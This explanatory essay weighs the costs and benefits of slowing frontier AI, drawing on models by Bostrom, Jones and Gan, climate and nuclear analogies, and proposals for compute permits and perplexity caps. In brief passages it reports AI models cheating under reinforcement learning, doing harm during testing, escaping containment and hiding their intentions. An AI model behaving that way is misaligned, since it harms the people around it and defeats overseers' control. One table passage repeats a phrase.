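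Relying on AI in place of climate policy would be much riskier, because ten more years of emissions at the 2021 rate would add about 0.2°C. Some of the damage might be irreversible by the time the technology arrived. Ice sheets take centuries to melt, but warming may make that melting unavoidable much sooner. Some studies suggest that the Atlantic current that warms Europe could begin to collapse before mid-century, although the earliest dates are highly speculative.

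Severe climate damage could also make AI harder to govern, because governments dealing with failed harvests and displaced people would have less time to work on AI safety agreements.

Governments that ran out of time might try to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. This would be cheap, and it would probably work, because large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. But the particles would only mask the warming. If countries kept emitting for 30 years and a war then stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise much faster than if there had been no spraying. Cutting emissions now would reduce the warming that the particles had to mask, no matter when advanced AI arrived.

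## How a delay can be weighed against the risk it removes

A slowdown would postpone some benefits, mainly medical ones, and might make a catastrophe less likely. Comparing the two requires a common unit, such as lives, years of life or money. Across several models that attempt this comparison, the best delay ranges from zero to many decades, depending on whose lives count, how dangerous AI is at the start and how quickly research makes it safer.

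### A choice between now and never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people alive today. All of them will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play are safe.

His simplest model allows two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the age of a typical person. With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone's risk of dying would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

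(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97%

Even a 96% chance of killing everyone would pass this test, because a 4% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 56 years of life. Hardly anyone would take that gamble. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom agrees that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading, since the model leaves out so much.

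The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead, launching would raise life expectancy only if (1 − x) × 60 > 40, which means a risk below 33%. If it added just two years to the original 40, the limit would be under 5%. The case for accepting a large risk therefore holds only if AI largely defeats ageing, and many useful new drugs would not be enough.

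### How long to wait

A slowdown is a choice about timing, so Bostrom also lets the risk fall while people wait. Let p be the risk of launching now, Δp the amount by which another year of safety research would lower it, and d the share of people who die in a year. If life after a successful launch is so long that the years before it hardly matter, each person simply wants the best chance of reaching it. Launching now gives a chance of 1 − p. Waiting a year gives (1 − d)(1 − p + Δp), because a person has to survive the year and then the launch. Leaving out one very small term, waiting is better when

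Δp > d × (1 − p)

People should therefore wait as long as the yearly fall in risk exceeds the yearly death rate times the chance of success.

Suppose the risk starts at 40% and shrinks by a tenth each year. The table compares the two sides of the rule, in percentage points, for two annual death rates. One is 2.5%, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. The other is about 0.75%, the share of the world's population that now dies each year.

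| Years already waited | Risk at launch | Gain from another year | Cost if 2.5% die each year | Cost if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 7 | 19% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.61 |
| 17 | 6.7% | 0.67 | 2.3 | 0.70 |

At the higher death rate, the cost of another year overtakes the gain after about 7 years. At the lower rate, this takes about 17. The same answers come from the formula

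t = (1 / r) × ln[p₀(d + r) / d]

where p₀ is the starting risk and r is about 0.105, the continuous rate that matches a fall of a tenth a year. Bostrom's full formula also counts the years that people live while they wait, which lengthens the two waits slightly, to 7.3 and 18.0 years.

The best length of delay depends on how quickly research reduces the risk, and slower research does not always justify a longer wait. With a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom would wait less than two years if the risk shrank by 90% a year, and 9.4 years if it shrank by 10% a year. If it shrank by only 1% a year, he would launch at once, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. People who agree that AI is very dangerous can therefore disagree about a slowdown because they differ on whether safety research will succeed.

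The waits also leave a good deal of danger. In the 7-year case, the launch still has a 19% chance of killing everyone. The rule allows this because, under it, a 19% chance that everybody dies is no worse than the certain death of 19% of people. Many people would disagree, including some who care only about the living, because in the second case the survivors would still have families, friends and a society.

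### Why the death rate is hard to choose

The death rate for people now alive starts low, because half of them are under about 31, and rises as they age, so neither rate in the table is quite right. At 2.5%, more than 200 million people would die next year, over three times as many as actually will. At a constant 0.75%, people would live for another 133 years on average. Children born later keep the world's overall death rate down, but Bostrom's model doesn't count them.

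If the death rate rises over time, the best wait falls between those for the two constant rates. If the death rate of today's population starts at 0.75% and grows by just under 4% of itself each year, people have about 40 years left on average, as Bostrom assumes. With the same starting risk and safety progress, the best wait is then about 13 years, nearly double the 7-year wait. This is only an illustration, but its pattern of deaths is more realistic than either constant rate.

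The average also hides a conflict between people of different ages. An 80-year-old with a 6% chance of dying each year would want to wait about one year. A 40-year-old whose yearly risk starts at 0.2% and doubles every eight years would want to wait about 16 years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best wait for society as a whole. He rejects the opposite view, that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and so has less claim to more years, partly because people in good health would probably still value those years.

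A rule based on the living would eventually allow the launch, even if the world repeated the calculation each year for the people then alive, because the risk also falls each year. One reader of the paper had worried that such a rule would postpone the launch forever. If the world's overall death rate stayed at 0.75%, repeating the calculation annually would move the launch from year 13 to about year 17.

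Better medicine would justify a longer delay. If existing AI and ordinary research halved the world's death rate, the best delay would rise from 17 years to about 23. Bostrom makes the same point about treatments for ageing, which would let most people survive a long delay. Using narrow AI widely in hospitals therefore helps patients now and reduces the harm a slowdown would do.

### Discounting future years

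Many people care less about a year of life the further off it is. With a constant death rate m and a discount rate ρ, a person's remaining life is worth 1 / (m + ρ) years at today's value. At a 3% discount rate, Bostrom's 1,400 years are worth about 33, and the ordinary 40 years about 18. Superintelligence then offers less than twice as much as normal life, instead of 35 times as much. If the choice is between building it now and never, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%.

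Discounting at this rate lengthens the 7.3-year wait in the worked example to 9.2 years. The effect is much larger when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 1% a year, Bostrom would launch at once without discounting but wait 29 years with it.

The effect can reverse if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, because impatient people also dislike waiting for a better life. If life after the launch were twice as good, the 29-year wait would disappear. Anyone who uses these models to oppose a slowdown therefore has to defend a guess about how good life with superintelligence would be, and nobody has much evidence for such a guess.

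### People who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. If those people count as much as the living, ordinary deaths matter far less to the timing, because humanity survives them. The d in the rule then becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, ends humanity during the wait, as in a 2021 model by Binder that Bostrom cites. If that chance were 0.1% a year, the best wait in the example would be about 36 years, and at 0.01% it would be about 57. These waits optimistically assume that researchers could keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year for decades.

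Even a little concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. One reader recalculated a case in which the risk starts at 20% and shrinks by a tenth each year. A purely selfish population would wait 8 months before launch and could then expect an average of 1,120 more years of life. If people were willing to give up a tenth of those years for later generations, leaving themselves over 1,000, they would wait 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of nearly 19%.

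Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that living people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Another critic pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the perspective correct on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. That is a reasonable defence of studying it. But few parents are indifferent to whether their grandchildren will exist, so his waiting times are better read as the minimum a fairly selfish population should accept than as advice to governments.

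### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones measures the benefits of AI in money as well as years. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should continue the rapid progress of AI and when they should stop. The working paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction, δ. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what they typically consume in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile when

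10% > δ × 6

If δ is 1%, the right side is 6% and people should go ahead, but if δ is 2%, it is 12% and they should stop at once. Both of Jones's risks are hypothetical, and they differ by far less than experts' estimates do.

Even if the risk of extinction is only 1% a year, people should eventually stop running the AI. As they grow richer, extra money improves their lives less, so survival becomes more valuable relative to further growth. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being levels off faster, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

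Jones also considers a single risk at launch, followed by permanent benefits. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. A larger γ means that extra money loses its value faster as people get richer.

| What AI brings | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth justifies hardly more risk than fast growth, because money can improve a life only so much. Longer lives justify far more risk. Cheap clean energy mainly makes people richer, although it also prevents some deaths from heat and dirty air, so on its own it would justify only a small risk of extinction. A cure for ageing would justify a much larger risk. The last row assumes that AI raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, well beyond anything medical AI has achieved.

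In this model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the highest acceptable risk, depending on what AI brings. If AI brings only unlimited wealth and γ is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, since more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because countless future people would live longer too. But this second result assumes the only choice is between using AI now and never using it. If a safer version could arrive ten years later, nearly all of those future people would still get their longer lives. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered.

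Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had stopped at a local optimum and missed better solutions. In the corrected results, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### The price of one year

A simpler approach is to ask how much a one-year delay must reduce extinction risk to save as many lives as it loses. The numbers here are illustrative and count only people now alive. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, somewhat higher than the 150,000 that other writers use, comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of humanity. If AI would end all deaths the day it arrived, a year's delay would lose about 62 million lives, and cutting extinction risk by 0.75 percentage points would save as many on average.

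If AI would prevent only a share s of deaths, the break-even point is

Reduction needed = s × 0.75 percentage points

For a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points is enough, or about one chance in 1,300.

Counting years of life lowers the break-even point further. Most people who die in a given year are old, and an ordinary cure might give each of them ten more years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths and each person saved lived ten more years, cutting extinction risk by about 0.02 percentage points would be enough. This adjustment doesn't apply if AI stops ageing, because an 80-year-old would then gain as much as anyone else.

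The IEA thinks existing AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. If a delay prevented one year of those cuts, the loss would be about $118 billion at an assumed social cost of carbon of $84 a tonne. A trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by roughly 0.45°C, so the extra warming would be about 0.0006°C. A slowdown limited to frontier AI would not cause this loss, because the cuts need no new models.

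We can also work out how large a cut in extinction risk would justify the one-year loss of $118 billion. If each life is worth $1 million, a tenth of the usual American figure, the lives of everyone on Earth are worth about $8 quadrillion. The break-even cut is then about 0.0014 percentage points, or one chance in 70,000. At $1,000 a tonne of carbon dioxide, it rises to about 0.017 points. Much of the harm from carbon dioxide falls on people not yet born, so anyone who counts them when pricing carbon should also count them when pricing extinction. Counting them would make the required cut smaller.

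### A trillion dollars on one side

Some estimates of the value of progress are much larger. Matt Clancy's *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, from April 2026, calculates what Americans would gain if their economy grew by 2.1% for one year instead of the usual 2%. Each person would have an extra $90 a year, which comes to $765 billion for 340 million people over 25 years of work.

Clancy assumes that health would improve faster too. American life expectancy has typically risen by about 0.1 years a year, so a year with 5% more progress would add another 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, to each person's life. At $282,000 for a year of life, the low end of the US government's range, those days are worth $479 billion across the population. The total is about $1.2 trillion, and a more detailed model that includes future people and discounting gives the same figure.

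Clancy's essay does not discuss the effects of AI or of slowing it down. In June 2026 a dispute arose over using its figure against an AI slowdown. Critics complained, fairly, that the figure counts the large benefits lost when progress slows a little but leaves out any catastrophe that a slowdown might prevent. Clancy has examined the risks of faster progress elsewhere, in work on whether faster science might help people to engineer pandemics.

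Clancy's prices can be used to value both the losses from a delay and the risk it removes. At $282,000 per year of life, 40 more years are worth about $11 million a person, or $3.8 quadrillion for all Americans. If a slowdown lowered US growth by a tenth of a percentage point for one year, it would break even by cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, or one chance in 3,200. If it lowered growth by a full point, with ten times the loss in income and health, the cut would have to be about 0.3 points. Both cuts are small compared with the risks that many AI researchers fear, but someone who thinks the danger is close to zero would consider them too large to achieve.

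### How much risk a year could remove

Slowing AI development lowers the total risk only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. Without that work, a delay prolongs the danger from models already in use, and each step to a stronger model adds the same danger whatever the speed.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, tests whether a regulator could limit both the danger and the delay. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task, which lasts 18 months if development runs at full speed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judges the chance of catastrophe over that period to be 75%, and the paper starts from that figure. The regulator's limits are a risk of roughly 1% a month and a delay of 12 months for each advance.

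Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, or just over 17 months for all of them. The company has 30 months, so the regulator can keep both the cap and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

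Gan proposes doing safety research first and then following the original path of development. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a company that starts a year late has four times as much. It can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. If research is only just productive enough for this method to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If research is as productive as Gan first assumed, 7.5 months of safety work at the start is enough, and customers lose about 4%.

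A reduction of 67 points would easily justify a year's delay, but it is that large mainly because the starting risk is 75%. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the same proportional cut in hazard would lower it to about 0.06%, a gain of 0.94 points. That is still slightly more than the 0.75 points needed to justify the delay if AI would end all deaths and the catastrophe would kill everyone. The comparison is encouraging for supporters of a slowdown, but it assumes that a year of research can remove 94% of the hazard, and nobody has measured how much it would remove.

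Some of the risk could be removed without a delay. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while development continues at full speed. Customers would give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. New models would still reach patients on time, although hospitals might find it harder to buy enough access to existing ones.

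### When a pause would help most

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once superintelligence is nearly ready and researchers can work with the actual system. He therefore favours developing AI quickly and pausing just before full release, usually for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds tests valuable because people can launch sooner if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, as long as those in charge are willing to act on the results.

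Gan's model gives a reason to start a pause earlier. Safety knowledge gained now protects people from every later model, and a pause at the end cannot undo an accident that has already happened. The attack on Hugging Face strengthens the case for starting earlier, because OpenAI's models did harm during testing, before any final release. Bostrom's advice is safest if developers can reliably contain a system while they study it, which they sometimes failed to do in 2026.

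Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could increase the danger. Work might move to secret or military projects, or to countries that take less care. If chips and methods kept improving while training stopped, AI capabilities might jump suddenly when it resumed. A temporary halt might also become permanent, and people alive today would then lose every benefit that depended on superintelligence.

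These dangers belong in the break-even calculation. Suppose a one-year pause has a three-in-four chance of cutting the risk by 2 points and a one-in-four chance of raising it by 2. On average it cuts the risk by 1 point, which is still more than the 0.75 needed to break even. If the two outcomes were equally likely, the pause would not reduce the risk on average, and even a very small medical loss would be enough to rule it out. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use up its own head start, because this needs no new system of enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. But that also means the pause could last only a few months.

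## What the move away from fossil fuels does and does not show

Nobody has measured how much danger a year of safety research would remove, so people on both sides look at how societies have handled other technologies. Supporters of a slowdown often choose fossil fuels. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Fossil fuels brought heat, transport and industry, but the companies that sold them did not pay for the damage.
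2. Societies can keep most of those benefits while phasing out the source of the harm.
3. Frontier AI also brings benefits, along with dangers that its developers do not pay for.
4. Societies can therefore limit frontier AI and keep most of its benefits.

How much a society loses by giving up fossil fuels depends on when it does so. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog essay written soon after the 2023 call for a pause, notes that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now. A country that had given up fossil fuels then would have lost most of its energy. Opponents of an AI slowdown can therefore also use this history to support their case. If Britain had stopped mining coal in 1800, there would have been less warming, but also less of the industrial growth that eventually produced cheap solar panels.

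### Harm that the seller does not pay for

Burning a tonne of coal releases roughly 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which does about $200 of damage at a social cost of $84 per tonne of carbon dioxide. If a power company and its customers together gain $50 from burning the coal, they will burn it, even though other people lose four times as much. Mark Gongloff, a climate columnist writing in the Taipei Times in July 2025, cites an estimate that unpriced environmental damage amounts to a subsidy of about $6 trillion a year for oil, gas and coal producers.

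AI developers have a similar incentive. Suppose launching a model early would earn a company an extra $10 billion and add 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If each life is worth $1 million, the expected loss to the world is about $800 billion. The company could lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to wait.

A government can charge a power plant for each tonne of carbon as it is emitted, but it cannot collect damages from an AI company after human extinction. It would have to set a charge or a rule in advance, based on a guess about the risk. An AI company may also create benefits that it cannot charge for, such as discoveries that other researchers use freely, which would give it too little reason to hurry. The comparison with fossil fuels shows why companies' own interests are a poor guide to the right speed of AI development, but not how much slower development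 should be.

Gongloff wants to tax AI for its effect on the climate, not for the danger of losing control of it. He says companies would treat a low tax as a normal business expense, while a high one could drive data centres to countries with weaker rules. The same problem applies to a tax aimed at loss of control.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2014 that a small chance of catastrophic warming could justify strong climate policy. The argument depends on how quickly outcomes become less likely as they get worse. Suppose each step up in severity does ten times as much damage. If each step is a hundred times less likely than the last, it adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss, and planners can largely ignore the worst cases. If each step is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much as the one before, and the worst cases dominate,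 a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

In 2026, Daniel Raimi, who studies how changes in energy affect workers and communities, applied Weitzman's argument to AI in Resources, the magazine of the research group Resources for the Future. Raimi does not know how likely an AI catastrophe is, but he thinks even a small chance is reason enough for lawmakers to build safeguards. He wants them to start immediately because some experts fear an AI catastrophe within several years, whereas the worst climate risks are decades or centuries away.

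Weitzman's reasoning strongly supports spending money on testing and monitoring, which cost little compared with what they protect. It is less decisive for a slowdown, because a small chance of disaster justifies a policy only if the policy makes disaster less likely overall, and a slowdown could create its own small chance of disaster. It might hand the lead to a reckless developer, or delay a medicine that would have stopped a terrible pandemic.

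### Workers and towns

Raimi also sees a lesson in how the energy transition affects coal, oil and gas workers. AI could displace tens of millions of people, from lorry drivers to accountants, and much faster than earlier economic changes did. Raimi suggests wage insurance, broader health coverage and job training, and perhaps a permanent fund like those Alaska and Norway built from oil revenue.

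The lesson is useful, but the cases differ because coal miners lose their jobs when governments limit coal, whereas accountants would lose theirs if governments let AI spread. A frontier slowdown would give accountants more time to prepare for future models, but not for those that employers already have. Extra time also doesn't guarantee preparation. As Raimi points out, the federal government has still not adopted a carbon price or many of the other policies that researchers have recommended for years.

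### What would replace frontier AI?

Electricity from wind heats a house as well as electricity from coal, so the owner can switch without caring about the climate. Some people who fear AI doubt that boycotts or divestment could slow it, because they see no comparable replacement for AI. They think investors abandoned fossil fuels only after solar panels and batteries became cheap enough to compete.

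Others reply that this gets the history partly backwards. Public pressure moved money into clean energy while it was still expensive. That investment helped make clean energy cheap, which then made regulation easier to pass. They add that AI does have substitutes, because companies often use it for work that specialised software or junior staff would otherwise do.

Both sides are partly right. Governments subsidised solar panels long before the panels could compete, and manufacturers learned to make them cheaply by making more of them. But even the early panels produced electricity, just as coal plants did, whereas mammography software will not prove theorems however much is spent on it.

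Existing and narrow AI can therefore substitute for frontier AI in breast screening and most near-term climate uses, so the fossil fuel comparison works best there. It works worst for the largest medical hopes, for which frontier AI may have no substitute.

Second Thoughts raises a related difficulty. Clean energy is now often cheaper than fossil fuels, so even people who don't care about warming adopt it, but safe AI is unlikely to become cheaper than unsafe AI. This may be too pessimistic about everyday faults. Customers dislike a model that cheats or deletes their files, so developers can earn money by fixing those problems. But customers cannot easily detect a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious harm, so they will not pay extra to avoid one.

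A short slowdown would also be much easier for AI companies to bear than decarbonisation is for coal companies. Decarbonisation closes coal mines for good, while a slowdown would let an AI company keep selling its current models and delay only the improved ones. But sales of current models help pay for the next ones, so if a slowdown relied on companies' goodwill, wider use of today's AI would also fund faster progress. A binding limit would prevent that while it lasted, although companies could still use the income to buy chips for when it ended.

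### Gradual damage and a hidden threshold

Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people emit, so a country that cuts its emissions by a tenth prevents about a tenth of the warming it would otherwise have caused. Many harms from AI are also gradual. Somewhat better models may lead to somewhat more spam, fraud and job losses. But Second Thoughts identifies one large exception, the threshold at which AI could escape human control, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

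Suppose a capability score is 100, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Moving to 110 carries a 10% chance of crossing it. If companies take two years over that step instead of one, the chance is still 10%. It falls only if people use the extra year to make more capable models safe. If their work raised the range by 5 points, to between 105 and 205, the chance would fall to 5%.

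The climate probably has thresholds too, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, so the difference is one of degree. But a climate policy can do some good even if nobody knows exactly where those thresholds are, because each tonne of emissions avoided also prevents damage that doesn't depend on crossing one.

An agreement on AI would need far fewer signatories than a climate agreement, because only a handful of companies build frontier AI, while greenhouse gases come from billions of vehicles, boilers and farm animals in nearly 200 countries. But one defector from an AI agreement could do far more damage. The other members of a climate agreement can still make nearly all of their planned cuts if a country that produces 2% of emissions leaves, but if one company leaves an AI agreement and builds a system that nobody can control, the restraint of the others may achieve nothing.

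Obstruction also affects decarbonisation and AI safety differently. Second Thoughts observes that red tape now mostly blocks green projects, because decarbonisation requires so much construction. Anything that slows construction may help AI safety, though it would also hold back useful applications.

### Permits for computing power

The European Union has limited emissions from power plants and heavy industry since 2005 by issuing a fixed number of tradable permits. Joel Christoph proposes something similar for AI in an article for the World Economic Forum in February 2026. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests that a regulator cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and sell permits to use it. Developers could trade the permits, and those with better safeguards would need fewer of them:

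Permits needed = computing power × risk multiplier

Suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ operations and costs $1 million. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 100 permits at a multiplier of 1. Independent evaluators might give a careful company a multiplier of 0.5, so that it paid $50 million, and a careless one a multiplier of 2, so that it paid $200 million. The careless company would then save money by adopting safeguards that earned it the lower rate, as long as they cost less than $150 million.

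Emissions covered by the European market have fallen by roughly 47%, according to Christoph, even though regulators issued too many permits at first and the price collapsed. The permits caused only part of that fall, since subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed. The market's early history is also a warning, because regulators had years to correct their mistakes, while Christoph believes that governments have only two or three years to set up a system for AI.

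Trading creates a more serious problem. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whichever factory emits it, so factories can trade permits without changing the total harm. Trading permits for computing power could increase the harm. If ten companies each had permits for 10²⁵ operations, one could buy the others' permits and train a single model with 10²⁶. The total computation would be the same, but that model could be much more dangerous than any of the ten smaller ones. The regulator would therefore also need to limit each training run.

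A fixed cap would weaken as training methods improved. If they became three times as efficient in a year, a company could use the same permits to build a model that had previously needed three times as much computing power. Companies can also improve models in ways that such rules may not cover. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, took 90% to 99% of the computing power used for training, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on later training and on data generated by other models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that many laws are based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the route to more capable AI, while companies are turning to models that spend longer reasoning about each answer.

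Christoph accepts that computing power is not itself harmful, that developers might split their work into pieces below the threshold, and that governments could use the monitoring for surveillance. He still thinks an imperfect price is better than none. That is reasonable if permits serve as an extra incentive for safety, but they would be a poor way to keep AI below a dangerous level of capability.

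### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed measuring what a model has learned instead of the computing power that went into it. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for continuing to build smarter AI but limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

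Their suggested measure is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had recommended a week earlier. It describes how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. If the model gives the correct fragment a probability pᵢ at each of N places, then

Loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Better models have lower scores.

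*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models on company code that was not in their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects the next important group of abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, possibly as soon as 2027.

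OpenAI gave up some commercial secrecy by publishing these useful figures. A limit on perplexity would also have an advantage over a limit on computing power, because it would count gains from more efficient pretraining. But perplexity is a much weaker measure than a tonne of carbon dioxide. AI companies' scores are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own private code, whereas a tonne is the same quantity everywhere. Scientists can also estimate the warming from a tonne before anyone emits it, but nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

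Anthropic's Kaplan published his own company's results in reply on 4 December and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he raised three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
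|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would treat GPT-4o and o1 the same, and it would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable A limit on loss would treat GPT-4o and o1 the same, and it would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own results show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit on loss would have missed most of the progress between them.

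Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its score worse without making the model weaker. An extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Companies can manipulate carbon accounts too, but an inspector can still measure a power plant's actual emissions.

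The third objection is that if regulators limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model rewarded for results can learn to cheat, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. A carbon price can also encourage harmful behaviour, such as clearing forest to grow fuel, but regulators can also measure the carbon that clearing releases.

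Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Ivanov fitted an equation to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting a model's score on a capability index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best publicly available models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the usual progress (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) continued without any fall in perplexity.

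If the same were true of the leading companies, they would make about as much progress in two years under a cap as in one year without it. The cap would probably slow them less than that, because they would move staff and chips to whatever it did not cover. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer directly to private frontier models. Even so, the result suggests that a perplexity limit could slow AI somewhat but not stop it at a chosen level.

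Kaplan would combine loss with measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to cheat, particularly if outside evaluators worked inside each company, as Amodei has proposed. OpenAI's leaders have not yet said who would check compliance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that their post also leaves open where the first limit should be and what would happen to a company that broke it.

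### Nuclear power as the rival comparison

Opponents of a pause often prefer to compare AI with nuclear power, another technology that offered large benefits and frightened people. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany announced a three-month suspension of its recent decision to extend the lives of its reactors, but by that summer parliament had voted to close every reactor by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

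In the United States, no company started building a new reactor between 1978 and 2013, although doing so was never illegal. Many people blame regulators, who kept adding requirements until new plants cost too much. Another cause was that demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, which is partly why they later cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978.

Both countries probably emitted more carbon dioxide as a result. Germany's reactors produced about 140 terawatt-hours in 2010. By 2023 renewable power had grown by more than that and coal power had fallen by about half, so Germany cut emissions despite the closures. But it still generated about 125 terawatt-hours from coal that year. If the old reactors had kept running and replaced all of that coal power, Germany would have emitted roughly 125 million tonnes less carbon dioxide, nearly a fifth of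 its total. That is an upper limit, since some of the oldest reactors would probably have closed by then anyway.

American officials predicted in 1973 that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it supplied about 20%. If reactors had met the forecast and replaced coal, they would have avoided about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2000 alone, more than half of what American power plants emitted. The forecast greatly overestimated demand and underestimated costs, so stricter regulation caused only part of this loss. People who want to limit AI should still take the loss seriously.

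However, the extra emissions came from the coal and gas plants that ran in place of reactors. During a frontier slowdown, people would mostly rely on existing AI and their own work, which are less dangerous than an uncontrolled superintelligence. The closest equivalent to burning more coal would be a pause that stopped careful developers while careless ones carried on. The nuclear example is therefore a better argument against a badly enforced pause than against pauses in general.

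The two countries also limited nuclear power in different ways. The United States stopped building reactors but kept most of its old ones running, and they have supplied about a fifth of its electricity since the late 1980s. Germany shut down working reactors. A slowdown that left today's AI in use would resemble the American case, while a law requiring hospitals to give up their existing AI tools would resemble the German one.

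### Could a pause become permanent?

Some critics fear that a temporary pause on AI would last for decades. A developer might have to prove that a new model was safe before work could resume, and nobody knows how to prove that a model is not hiding its intentions, so the pause would continue by default. It might also attract new supporters with other motives, such as protecting jobs. Bostrom fears a sudden jump in capability when training resumes, and that prospect would give governments another reason to extend the pause.

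Some past halts to research or technology were temporary, while others have lasted. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and resumed them within about two years under new safety rules. The US government stopped funding certain research on making viruses more dangerous in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. But bans on human cloning have lasted, and Germany's three-month suspension of some nuclear reactors led to their permanent closure.

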